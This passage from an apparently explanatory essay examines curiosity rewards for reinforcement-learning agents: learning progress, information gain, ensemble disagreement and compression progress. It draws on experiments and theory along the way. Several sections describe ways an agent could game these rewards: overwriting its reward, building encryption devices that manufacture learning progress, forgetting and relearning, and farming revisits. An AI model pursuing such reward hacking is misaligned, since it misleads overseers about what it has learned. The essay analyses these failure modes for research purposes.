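Both cases satisfy the theorem. In case B, the agent gets twice the reward for about half the information gain, because it was already nearly sure. The theorem proves that c × r is a ceiling on information gain, so "monotone indicator" is the wrong name for the result. A reward near zero means that the agent's beliefs can't have changed much, but an overseer couldn't take a large reward as proof that the agent had learned a lot. The ceiling also loosens as data accumulate, because in the standard case c is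 half the number of data points.

The reward the program computes also differs from the idealised one. The theorem averages over every model the agent considers possible, while g estimates the average error of one earlier model. The idealised r is never negative, but the computed reward is negative whenever the latest prediction error is larger than g's estimate.

A second theorem is meant to show that the program needs g and couldn't just compare f with one earlier setting of itself. The argument is that this comparison can be negative even when the information gain is positive. But the proof requires a setting more likely than θ_D, and none exists because the researchers choose θ_D to be the most likely setting. A saved copy of the old model might even be steadier in front of a television, since the old and new versions would face the same picture and their errors would largely cancel.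 The experiments don't compare the two designs.

### Results with and without noise

The first experiment repeats Mavor-Parker and colleagues' test with predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. With LPM, the rewards for both kinds of pair reached about zero after roughly 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds differently along the way, so an agent would have temporarily preferred one kind.

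The second was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. Each method ran ten times in each of three versions: one without noise, one with a wall showing random pixels, and one where a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs.

The paper's text and graph are inconsistent about the version without noise. According to the text, LPM visited the most places in every version, averaging 1,347.6 across them. In the graph, EDT leads without noise, with 1,276.1 places. EDT rewards situations far from any the agent has visited in the same episode. LPM's stated average implies that it visited about 1,269 places without noise. A gap of seven places hardly matters, but it means that LPM's advantage in this maze appeared only when there was noise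 to avoid.

The same pattern is clearer in MountainCar, the driving task where noise hurt random network distillation less than it hurt the other two repairs. The action that triggers the noise also freezes the car. The researchers divided the possible situations into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached, averaged over five runs. The competing methods included EDT; an ensemble, which trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree; and EME, which rewards large differences between one situation and the next.

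| Method | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than LPM. With noise, LPM explored the most, but it led the ensemble by six percentage points, and its results varied by about 15 points between runs. The evidence that noise reduces exploration less for LPM than for the other methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that LPM explores more than an ensemble.

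In Atari games, where idle actions again brought up random photographs, LPM had the highest task reward in four of six comparisons. With the noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME did best in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. LPM's intrinsic reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then spiked when the agent reached a part of the game it had never seen.

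In most of these tests the noise replaces the agent's view of the world. Like variance subtraction, LPM therefore offers some protection against input tampering, but only when the false input is random.

The update loop also has a weakness. Neither network changes between updates, so an agent that repeats the same step receives the same reward each time, even though it improved only once. The next update normally ends this. An agent that could halt the updates would keep receiving the reward, as it could with prediction error, and would appear to make steady progress after it had stopped learning.

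### Do people follow progress?

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* cites research on human curiosity as its inspiration. That research shows that progress influences what people choose to do, but also that they spend a lot of time on noise.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied 382 people playing an online game. Players guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and the monsters came from four families. In one family, a single visible feature decided the answer. In another, one of two features did. In a third, the answer depended on both features, and in the fourth it was random. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, players chose which family to guess about for 250 rounds. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four families and announced a test. The other 186 could play however they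 liked.

The people who were trying to learn spent 36.9% of their rounds on the random family, well above the 25% expected from choosing evenly. The others spent 23.4% of their rounds there and preferred the easiest family. One plausible reason is that people who are told to learn about all four families, and don't know that one is random, will work on the one they keep getting wrong.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices:

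appeal of a family = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × recent progress

Recent success was the number of right guesses in the last 15, and recent progress was the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15. For 71% of the people preparing for the test and 74% of the rest, the formula with both terms fitted better than a formula with only one of them or a model of random choice. But the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08), with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Many people must therefore have had negative weights and tended to leave families where they were improving. The better fit shows that progress affects choices, but not that people in general seek it.

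Players who did seek progress learned more. Of those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong, much like an agent rewarded for prediction error. After about 80 rounds, the second group chose the random family more and more often. This is a correlation, and the choices that determined each player's weights also determined what that player had a chance to learn.

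Fifteen guesses are also too few to judge progress reliably. On the random family, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the difference in success rate between the two halves of the record has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. A player who cared only about progress would often have seen apparent progress there by chance.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found clearer signs of progress-seeking in a game with no prizes and no instructions about what to learn. The study analysed data from 55 students, who clicked along a hedge to guess where a cartoon character would reappear. Each of the three characters hid around a favourite spot. One strayed far from its spot, one stayed close but often changed its favourite spot, and one was in between. Players could switch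 characters at any time.

Players were more likely to stay with a character while their guesses were improving. A rise of one standard deviation in progress lowered the rate of leaving by about 12%. When they did switch, novelty influenced their choice of the next character more than expected progress did. Each additional unit of novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected progress, though the effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players never got better at predicting the character that strayed furthest, and they liked it least.

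Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a similar game. Earlier research on adults had not found an effect of progress. In one experiment that Poli and colleagues describe, people chose among 64 games, and their own reports of their improvement did not predict what they played next. They drifted towards harder and new games. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be bad at reporting their own progress even if it guides them.

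The strongest evidence that noise can hold people's attention comes from *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). People explored an environment similar to the maze with the television. It had 61 states, each shown as a picture on a screen, and in all but three of them the player clicked one of three discs to move on. Six states formed a path to the prizes, two were traps, and three were the prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 formed a random zone, where two of the discs led to another random picture from the zone and the third always led back to the path.

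Players had to reach a prize five times. The researchers set the odds so that each player would only ever reach one of the three prizes, and which one varied between players. The analysis covered 57 people. During the first search, they learned to avoid the traps but spent more time in the random zone in the second half than in the first.

After that first success, players who had found the 2-franc prize had good reason to keep looking for a better one. They searched for just as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones, although they could in principle have worked out that the random zone led nowhere. Some players went back to the zone even after finding the 4-franc prize, when they had nothing better to look for. When asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 players got the whole path right, so they weren't simply lost.

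Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the players' choices. The model that rewarded novelty, meaning visits to rarely seen states, fitted best. Information gain came second, ahead of surprise and a model with no intrinsic reward. The researchers group measures of learning progress with information gain because both fade with experience. The players' interest in the random zone did not fade in that way. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), which reported an earlier experiment without a random zone, also favoured novelty. The newer models have about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers treat them as summaries of behaviour that may not match people's mental processes.

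Differences between the games probably explain some of the disagreement. Poli and colleagues' noisiest character kept reappearing in slightly different places, so it soon stopped being new. The random zone offered 50 different pictures, and players were searching for a prize that could have been behind any of them. This gave them good reason to try unfamiliar places, even if doing so taught them little about how the world works.

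Simulations in *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) support the idea that the best reward depends on the goal. With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain were the best at discovering every state and building an accurate model. Agents that sought novelty were the best at spreading their visits evenly, which helps when something valuable may later appear in a familiar place. Agents that sought both came close to the best result on all three measures, but the novelty reward would still draw them to a television that endlessly shows new pictures.

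## An alarm that may never ring: information gain

Since learning progress is an imperfect stand-in for information gain, the alternative is to compute the change in belief itself. Let θ stand for one possible account of how the world works. The agent holds a belief p(θ) before an observation o and a belief p(θ | o) after it. The information gain is the divergence of the new belief from the old:

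information gain = average of log [p(θ | o) ÷ p(θ)], averaged over the new belief

The agent knows this number only after it has seen o. To choose an action it needs the expected value, averaged over everything it might see. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this in 1956 as a measure of how much an experiment is worth, and it has a convenient second form:

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

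H is entropy, and each θ gives its own prediction of the next observation. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew θ. The difference is the epistemic part.

### What a coin toss is worth

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average prediction for the first toss is 50% heads, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. (Nats measure information using natural logarithms.) Someone who knew p would usually be less uncertain, because many values of p make one side much more likely. The entropy of their prediction, averaged over all values of p, is exactly 0.5 nats. The first toss therefore gives 0.193 nats of information about p, the difference between the two entropies. The first formula gives the same answer, because heads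 turns the flat belief into one proportional to p, and the divergence between the two is ln 2 − ½.

Now suppose the agent has seen 49 heads and 49 tails. It still predicts 50% heads, so the next toss brings 0.693 nats of surprise, as before. But its belief has concentrated around p = 0.5, so knowing p exactly would hardly improve its prediction. The average entropy is now 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100, or about 0.688, and the next toss is expected to provide about 0.005 nats of information. Over a million tosses, the agent can expect a total of about 6.5 nats of information and 500,000 nats of surprise.

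Gerstner, in *Intrinsically motivated exploration*, a set of worked solutions for a university course, derives a simple link between the two quantities. The agent there predicts by counting past outcomes, and information gain means the sum of the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities:

information gain = 2 × prediction error ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that situation. At a television, the prediction error stays high, but n keeps growing, so the reward fades.

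*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if the agent's beliefs converge on the truth, the information-gain reward converges to zero and the value of each policy converges to its value under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. It also assumes exact beliefs, which no agent with a large neural network has.

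### A belief about every weight

An exact belief about a neural network would cover every possible setting of all its weights. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used an approximation. Instead of a single value, each weight has a bell curve with its own centre and width, and a narrow curve means that the agent is sure of that weight. The method runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the result in a memory.
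2. The program works out how far one training step on that result would move the bell curves, and computes the divergence of the new curves from the old.
3. It divides this divergence by a typical recent value.
4. The agent receives its task reward plus η times the result, where η is a constant, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
5. At regular intervals, the program trains the network on random samples from the memory.

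Houthooft and colleagues tried this on simulated control tasks that gave no reward until the agent succeeded, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded, and agents with a prediction-error reward also did poorly. VIME agents reached the goal in most cases. None of these tasks included a noisy television.

The third step weakens the link with the theory. If every divergence halves, the ratios stay the same, so this reward needn't fade as the agent learns. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division is harmless because the differences between observations vanish once the model has learned everything. That may be true at the end, but it doesn't guarantee that the division is harmless during the long period of learning before then.

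### Models that disagree

VIME computes its reward after the agent has acted, so the agent has to find something informative by chance before it can learn to look for more. The second form of the formula avoids this because it requires only an ensemble of models that all fit the past reasonably well, and their predictions for an action the agent has not yet taken. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) trained each model on a different part of the agent's history and had the agent plan how to reach states where the models' predictions disagreed.

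Suppose an ensemble has two models, and both predict that the television's next pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each model's own prediction, so the expected information gain is 0. The agent has never tried the door next to the television. One model assigns probability 1 to the door being locked, and the other assigns probability 0. Their average prediction again has 1 bit of entropy, but each model's own prediction has 0 bits, so the expected information gain from trying the door is 1 bit.

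Shyam and colleagues tested the idea in a corridor of 50 positions, with the left and right controls swapped in about half of them. Their agent tried every move within about 15 attempts, while two competing methods had covered 40% of the moves after 60 attempts. When they turned one end into a trap with random effects, the agent slowed down but still finished exploring.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used a simpler version. Five models each make a single guess about the next observation, and the reward is the variance of their guesses. In the one-pixel world, all five would eventually guess 0.5 for the channel button, and the reward would vanish. In a copy of the maze with the television, agents with this reward did better than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

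Subtracting the noise also helped in a version of the driving task where noise varied from place to place. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents planning for expected information gain solved it in 18 of 20 runs. Agents planning for the entropy of the average prediction, which is the same formula without the subtraction, solved it in 8.

Disagreement is still only a proxy. Noise reduced the ensemble's exploration in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, and three other results suggest ways the proxy can fail.

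The first concerns the noise level. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) assumes a fixed amount of noise to derive the variance of the guesses as an approximation to information gain, and *CIG* (2026), a recent ensemble method, keeps that assumption. But an agent learns less from an observation when there is more noise. If its belief about an average outcome is a bell curve with variance v, and the noise has variance σ², the information gain from one observation is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²). With v = 1, that is 0.35 nats when σ² is 1 and 0.005 nats when σ² is 100. The models disagree equally in both cases, so the agent would get the same reward.

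Training can also make the models agree while the agent is still ignorant. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that if more training brings every model closer to the same predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even when the agent collects no new data.

Finally, disagreement may be least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where an explorer most needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the disagreement among five models with their actual errors. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 when they were random. So an overseer shouldn't take low disagreement in unfamiliar territory to mean that the agent has little left to learn.

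### Inspect or play

Viteri and colleagues avoided these approximations by assuming exact beliefs and a policy that earns the most reward possible. They asked how much such a policy would find out. No agent is trained in this analysis, so if the best policy explores badly, the cause must be the reward and not the learning algorithm. But the results don't predict what a trained agent would do.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

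- **Inspect.** The machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring. Its display then stays off for good.
- **Play.** The agent gets no report, but the display stays on. Each press of a button brings up a digit, which the agent controls, and a colour, which is as random as a coin toss.

From then on, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At each alarm step the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, whichever mode it chose. It knows exactly how the display works, so it learns nothing from the display. Before it starts, it assigns a probability of ½ to the alarm never ringing, ¼ to its ringing at the first alarm step, ⅛ to its ringing at the second, and so on.

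Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether someone who doesn't know the machine's setting could use everything the first policy observed to simulate a history of the second. They can use random numbers and let the first policy run for as long as they like. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if, for every possible setting, the simulated histories can match the probabilities of the second policy's real histories as closely as desired.

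An inspector's history passes this test. The forger copies the alarm observations, works out the digits from the known rule and tosses a coin for each colour. The forged history has the same probabilities as a real player's.

A player's history fails in the other direction, because the forger has to supply the startup report. Suppose the alarm has been silent for a thousand steps. It might never ring, or it might ring at step 1,001, and the history would look the same in both cases. If the forger reports "it will ring" with probability x, the report is wrong with probability x in the first case and 1 − x in the second. At least one of these is ½ or more. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could be set to ring later still. A policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of exactly (1 − s)/2, so only a policy that always inspects explores completely.

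### Rewards that lead the agent to play

Several common intrinsic rewards lead to play instead. Like watching the television in the maze, this is stimulus-chasing and not tampering.

One kind of reward is larger for observations the agent has seen less often: 1 for the first sighting, 1/√2 for the second, 1/√3 for the third. An inspector almost always sees a blank display and a silent alarm, so nearly all its observations fall into one category and its rewards shrink quickly. A player can spread its observations over several categories. Over 100 steps, an inspector gets at most 20.6, while a player can guarantee at least 25.2. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips the inspection when the reward is summed over 64 or more steps. Over unlimited steps, every policy's total is infinite, so all policies tie.

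Surprise leads to the same choice at every discount factor below 1. At startup both options give 2 bits of surprise, because the inspection report also comes with a random colour. After that, each colour on the display gives a player 1 more bit, while the inspector's blank display gives none.

Empowerment rewards an agent for control. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions could influence what it will observe. A player's buttons determine the digit on the display, which gives the player 1 bit of empowerment at every display step. An inspector gives up that control permanently, so an agent that maximises empowerment never inspects.

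Viteri and colleagues also built a three-state world in which the agent is rewarded for spreading its time evenly across states. One action leads to a state that reveals an unknown fact about the world, and the other leads to one of two states at random. The random action spreads the agent's visits more evenly, so an agent that maximizes this reward never learns the fact.

### Two bits either way

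When the reward is information gain and the discount factor is below 1, the best policy always inspects. The table gives the expected gain in bits. The rows for the alarm steps follow from the starting probabilities.

| Stage | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First alarm step | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Third alarm step | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| All later alarm steps | 0.13 | 0.41 |
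| Total | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The inspector learns more at the start, so discounting favours it. At a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting is worth about 1.68 and playing about 1.27. Without discounting, every policy, including those that never inspect, earns exactly 2 bits, which is all of the agent's initial uncertainty. The Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities, follows the same pattern, with an undiscounted total of 2/3 for every policy.

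Whether the tie is a flaw depends on whether we judge the policies by their average error or their worst-case error. After a thousand silent alarm steps, a player is almost certain that the alarm will never ring, and under its own starting beliefs it is almost certainly right. Averaged over those beliefs, the forger's error shrinks to zero. It stays at ½ only in the worst case, where the alarm is set to ring after the forger stops waiting. The two policies can reasonably be called equal in the long run if we trust the starting probabilities, but not if we need a correct answer by a fixed date for every alarm setting.

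### Three bits in stages or four at once

A second example shows that not every reward for changing beliefs is safe. Four unknown bits describe the world, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. Viteri and colleagues compared information gain and Brier with two rewards from earlier work on knowledge-seeking agents, Absolute and Hellinger. The table shows the undiscounted totals.

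| Reward | What it adds up at each step | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Divergence of the new belief from the old, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute | Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | Squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The last two rewards give the agent more for learning less. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining worlds. Those worlds lose a total probability of ½ and the others gain ½, so the agent's Absolute reward is 1. Learning all four bits at once moves almost all of the probability, but the reward for a single step can never exceed 2. The agent therefore earns more by learning one bit in each of three steps than by learning all four bits in one step. This is still true at any discount factor of 0.9 or more.

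Information gain has no such ceiling. Its expected total equals the overall fall in the agent's uncertainty, however the agent divides its learning into steps. Brier has the same property with a different measure of uncertainty, so neither gives the agent an incentive to choose slow, partial learning to collect more reward. Yet without discounting, information gain and Brier allow a tie, while the Absolute and Hellinger rewards still lead the agent to inspect the alarm. Testing a reward in only one of these environments would be misleading.

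### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that the tie at the alarm can't occur when there are finitely many possible worlds, provided that the agent gives each world a nonzero probability and has finitely many actions and observations. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another also has a higher undiscounted total of information gain, or of Brier. If some policy explores completely, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that do.

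The proof uses the average error to bound the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability a, and the forger's average error is ε, then the error in any one world is at most ε/a. With a = 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01 in every world. The alarm has no least likely setting, because the probabilities keep halving, so the average error gives no such guarantee.

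The theorem doesn't extend to discounted rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between learning one bit now and learning two bits a step later. At a discount factor of 0.4, the single bit is worth 1 and the two bits are worth 0.8, so the agent chooses the single bit and learns less. Complete exploration may also be impossible. If the first action can reveal either of two unknown bits but never both, every policy leaves at least one of them unknown.

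For infinite sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that never misses an improvement. They make an endless list of short experiments that the agent could have run from the start, chosen so that every possible experiment closely resembles one on the list. For each experiment they take the error that remains when a forger uses the policy's history to imitate it. The score is

score = 1 − (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …)

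where the weights w are positive and sum to 1. A policy that explores strictly better has a lower error on at least one experiment and a higher error on none, so its score must be higher.

No algorithm can compute this score for every policy, even when there are only two possible worlds and they differ in a single unknown bit. For any computer program, there is a policy that runs the program a little further at each step and reveals the bit only if the program stops. That policy's score would be high if the program eventually stops and low if it runs forever, so computing the score would settle whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. We can still find a good policy in particular cases, including this one, where the agent can simply reveal the bit at once.

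### A test on short plans

A practical version has to limit the number of steps. Viteri and colleagues took 22 small sets of four or eight worlds and computed the best three-step plans for several rewards. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are 128 three-step plans. One of their methods chose the plan whose history was best, on average, at imitating all 128. They then measured how badly each method's plan did at imitating the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans.

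The average-error method beat Brier in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But Brier was a weak benchmark. Another method minimised the largest error instead of the average, while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error plan. It beat that plan in 15 sets, tied in one and lost in six. So aiming directly at imitation helps, but how the errors are combined also matters.

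Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after they had looked at the 22 cases, which makes the results less convincing. In an earlier benchmark, for which they had fixed the standard of success in advance, a related score had no wins, five ties and five losses against Brier.

### If the machine had a tampering button

The agent can't change its reward in any of these environments, because Viteri and colleagues calculate each reward from its definition and there is no stored number to overwrite. Suppose the alarm machine had another startup button, which did nothing except write an enormous number into the program that rewards the agent. If the agent already knew what the button did, pressing it would bring no information gain, and the best policy under the defined reward would still be to inspect. But an agent trained on the numbers it receives would learn to press the button if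 it ever tried it. The theorems identify rewards that lead to exploration as long as the agent receives them as defined.

The criterion for good exploration wouldn't reveal tampering either. Suppose a different button let the agent read its reward program, as the cleaning robot did, without missing any other observations. If the code was new to the agent, a forger could turn the history of an agent that read it into the history of one that didn't, but not the reverse. The agent that read the code would therefore count as the better explorer.

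## A box that encrypts and then reveals: manufactured learning progress

Rewards based on learning progress or information gain don't encourage an agent to watch a noisy television, because the noise never becomes predictable. But an agent could still earn these rewards by generating noise that it can later make predictable. This idea arose as an objection to compression progress, a broader version of learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed as a general explanation of curiosity.

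### Paying for saved bits

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from the link between understanding data and storing it compactly. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer bits than a list of positions would take. A compressor is a program that uses regularities like this to shorten a record. A good predictor can serve as a compressor by giving short codes to the events it expects.

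His agent works in four steps:

1. It stores every observation, action and reward.
2. It spends some of its computing time on improving its compressor.
3. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward for the bits saved.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for actions that lead to more savings.

The simplest version of the reward is

reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new compressor

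Both compressors must encode the same history, up to the latest observation. Otherwise each new observation would lengthen the record and hide the improvement.

As with learning progress, an agent soon stops getting reward from a dark room or white noise. Schmidhuber compared this to choosing a song. One you have just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm may seem too irregular. He called data beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to encode it, and interesting while that number is falling. He argued that science, art, music and jokes are all by-products of the drive to reduce that number. His evidence was partly anecdotal. While learning to juggle, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

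### Yudkowsky's objection

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By later accounts, he recommended compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected from the audience. Yudkowsky retold the exchange at Stanford in 2016, in a talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *AI Alignment*.

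Yudkowsky argued that the agent would earn more of this reward by building an encryption device than by doing science. The device would generate a random secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveal the key. The encrypted stream would look like noise until the key was revealed, and then it would compress to almost nothing. The agent could then start again with a new key.

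The device must keep the key out of the agent's records until the reveal. If the agent chose the key and remembered it, its compressor could use the key from the start, and the reveal would save no bits.

*Driven by Compression Progress* makes a more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky attacked. It adds the curiosity reward to an external reward and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. The objection is strongest when compression is the agent's only goal. If the agent also has a task reward, the device would compete with the task, as the television did in the maze.

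Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits a similar thought experiment to Steve Rayhawk. The agent records 2n bits from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. It then looks up the n-bit seed. Before, it needed about 2n bits to store the sequence, and now it needs only the seed and the generator's code. A larger n gives a larger reward, although most people would find the discovery very dull.

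Rayhawk's sequence hides no message, but producing it is nearly the same as encrypting one. A common way to encrypt a stream of bits is to flip each bit where the generator outputs a 1. Encrypting a stream of all ones this way gives the generator's output with every bit flipped.

### A thousand ones

Suppose the device masks a string of 1,000 ones using a generator with a 128-bit key, and the agent already has the generator's code. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a computer that tested a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. A compressor with realistic computing power therefore finds no pattern and stores all 1,000 bits.

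The key adds 128 bits to the history when it arrives. The improved compressor then needs to store only the key and an instruction, perhaps 20 bits long, to mask a thousand ones with that key.

| Compressor | Bits needed before it uses the revealed key | Bits needed afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing power | 1,128 | about 150 | about 980 |
| Unlimited computing power | about 150 | about 150 | about 0 |

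The unlimited compressor gets almost no reward from the reveal because it has already found the key by trying keys until the stream decrypted to something regular.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that supports the first row. A secure generator stretches k random bits into n. The output has only k bits of entropy in the usual sense, but an observer with realistic limits on computing time can do almost no better than treat it as n random bits. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

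A second device with a new key would earn another 980 bits. A stream of a million ones would earn nearly a million bits, still with a 128-bit key. In the one-pixel corridor, learning progress could never total more than the initial error. Here it has no such limit, because every device adds new material to the history and, as Viteri and colleagues point out, rewards that compare different histories need not add up to a fixed total.

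### Would information gain be safer?

When an agent is rewarded for information gain, its reward for the reveal depends on what it has beliefs about. If it has beliefs about the key, it considers 2¹²⁸ keys equally likely before the reveal and knows the right one afterward, so it gains 128 bits, however long the stream is. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain those 128 bits from the stream and nothing from the reveal.

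Now suppose the agent has beliefs only about lasting facts, such as how the device works, and treats each key as a chance event, like a coin toss. Once it understands the device, a new key changes none of these beliefs, so the key is worth nothing.

The second model prevents the trick, but it could also make the agent ignore facts worth knowing, such as the combination of a safe, which is as arbitrary as an encryption key but which a robot might need. With the first model, the agent can keep building devices and gain 128 bits from each. The proof that information-gain rewards fade assumes that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth, but each new device gives the agent something new to learn. Information gain therefore limits the reward from each device, but not the number of devices that can produce it.

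Houthooft and colleagues show that a Bayesian version of compression progress is the same divergence as information gain, with the old and new beliefs swapped. If the agent still has a one-in-a-million doubt about the key after the reveal, spread evenly over the other keys, the swapped measure gives about 20 bits. As the doubt shrinks to zero, the reward from this one key grows without limit, while information gain stays at about 128 bits.

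### Forgetting and relearning

An agent might also earn the same progress twice by losing it in between. In the corridor, the squared error falls from 0.25 to almost zero. If the model forgot the corridor and the error rose to 0.25 again, the agent could relearn it. The profit depends on how the reward program treats the rise:

- If a rise counts as negative progress, as in Oudeyer and colleagues' system, the cycle earns nothing overall.
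- If the program ignores rises, each cycle earns 0.25.
- If the program rewards changes in either direction, as Chartouny and colleagues recommend, each cycle earns 0.5.

Neural networks forget easily, because training on new material can overwrite what they learned before. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that practised several skills, such as reaching for a cube and pushing it. When the agent forgot a skill it had mastered, its measured learning progress on that skill rose. The reward did some good here, because it led the agent to practise the skill again and relearn it.

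Forgetting causes more trouble when the reward is prediction error, because the agent is rewarded again for visiting familiar places. In *Never Forget* (2019), an agent that used inverse-dynamics features kept exploring paths it had already visited because its model had forgotten them. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) reports the same problem and suggests that researchers usually overlook it because, in most tests, every episode starts from the same place.

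In all three cases the forgetting was accidental, and none of the experiments shows an agent learning to forget in order to get reward. But an agent could learn this without any understanding of what it was doing. If places gave more reward after a long absence, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to stay away and come back later, which would be farming. An agent that erased part of its own model would be tampering, because it would be changing what the reward program reads.

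Schmidhuber's rule of storing everything helps against accidental forgetting because the agent can retrain on its old records. The rule would not stop an agent from damaging its compressor on purpose.

### Would an agent bother?

The trick requires a compressor that can use the key but can't find it by search. Many curious agents can't use the key. A network trained to predict the next camera image, for example, probably couldn't decrypt anything even with the key in view. To fool Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, the device would also have to reveal its key while the stream was still running, because the method scores only the latest prediction. But an agent that can write and run its own programs could decrypt the stream in a fraction of a second once it had the key, and faster computers wouldn't let it search 2¹²⁸ keys any time soon.

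One possible defence is to count computing time as well as compressed size. *Driven by Compression Progress* suggests a measure in which saving one bit is worth as much as halving the running time. Looks calculates that an n-bit seed would then save at most about log n bits, because a program could find the seed by search in roughly n × 2ⁿ steps, which the measure counts as only n + log n bits.

This calculation seems to leave out the roughly n bits of the sequence that the search program must store to recognise the right seed. Its total is therefore about 2n + log n bits, and knowing the seed still saves about n. For the thousand ones, counting time would cut the reward from about 980 bits to about 125. Longer streams would no longer bring much more reward, but the agent could still get some from each new key.

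The effort of building the device is another reason for doubt, because Schmidhuber expects an agent to lose interest in data that would take more effort to make compressible than other data would. That might discourage the agent from building the first device, but the next one needs only a new key and another stream of ones. An agent could learn to do this repeatedly, just as it learned to open Schmidhuber's red boxes, each with a new pattern inside.

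Few sources of learning progress could match the device per bit observed, though the rest of the world may offer so much progress that the agent would never need it. Compression can't save more bits than a record contains, and when the device masks a million ones, the agent can save more than 99.9% of them. A scientific law that explained years of stored observations could produce more progress at once. But the agent would then need to find another law, which may be harder each time, whereas it could keep getting new keys as easily as before.

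### Does past progress predict more?

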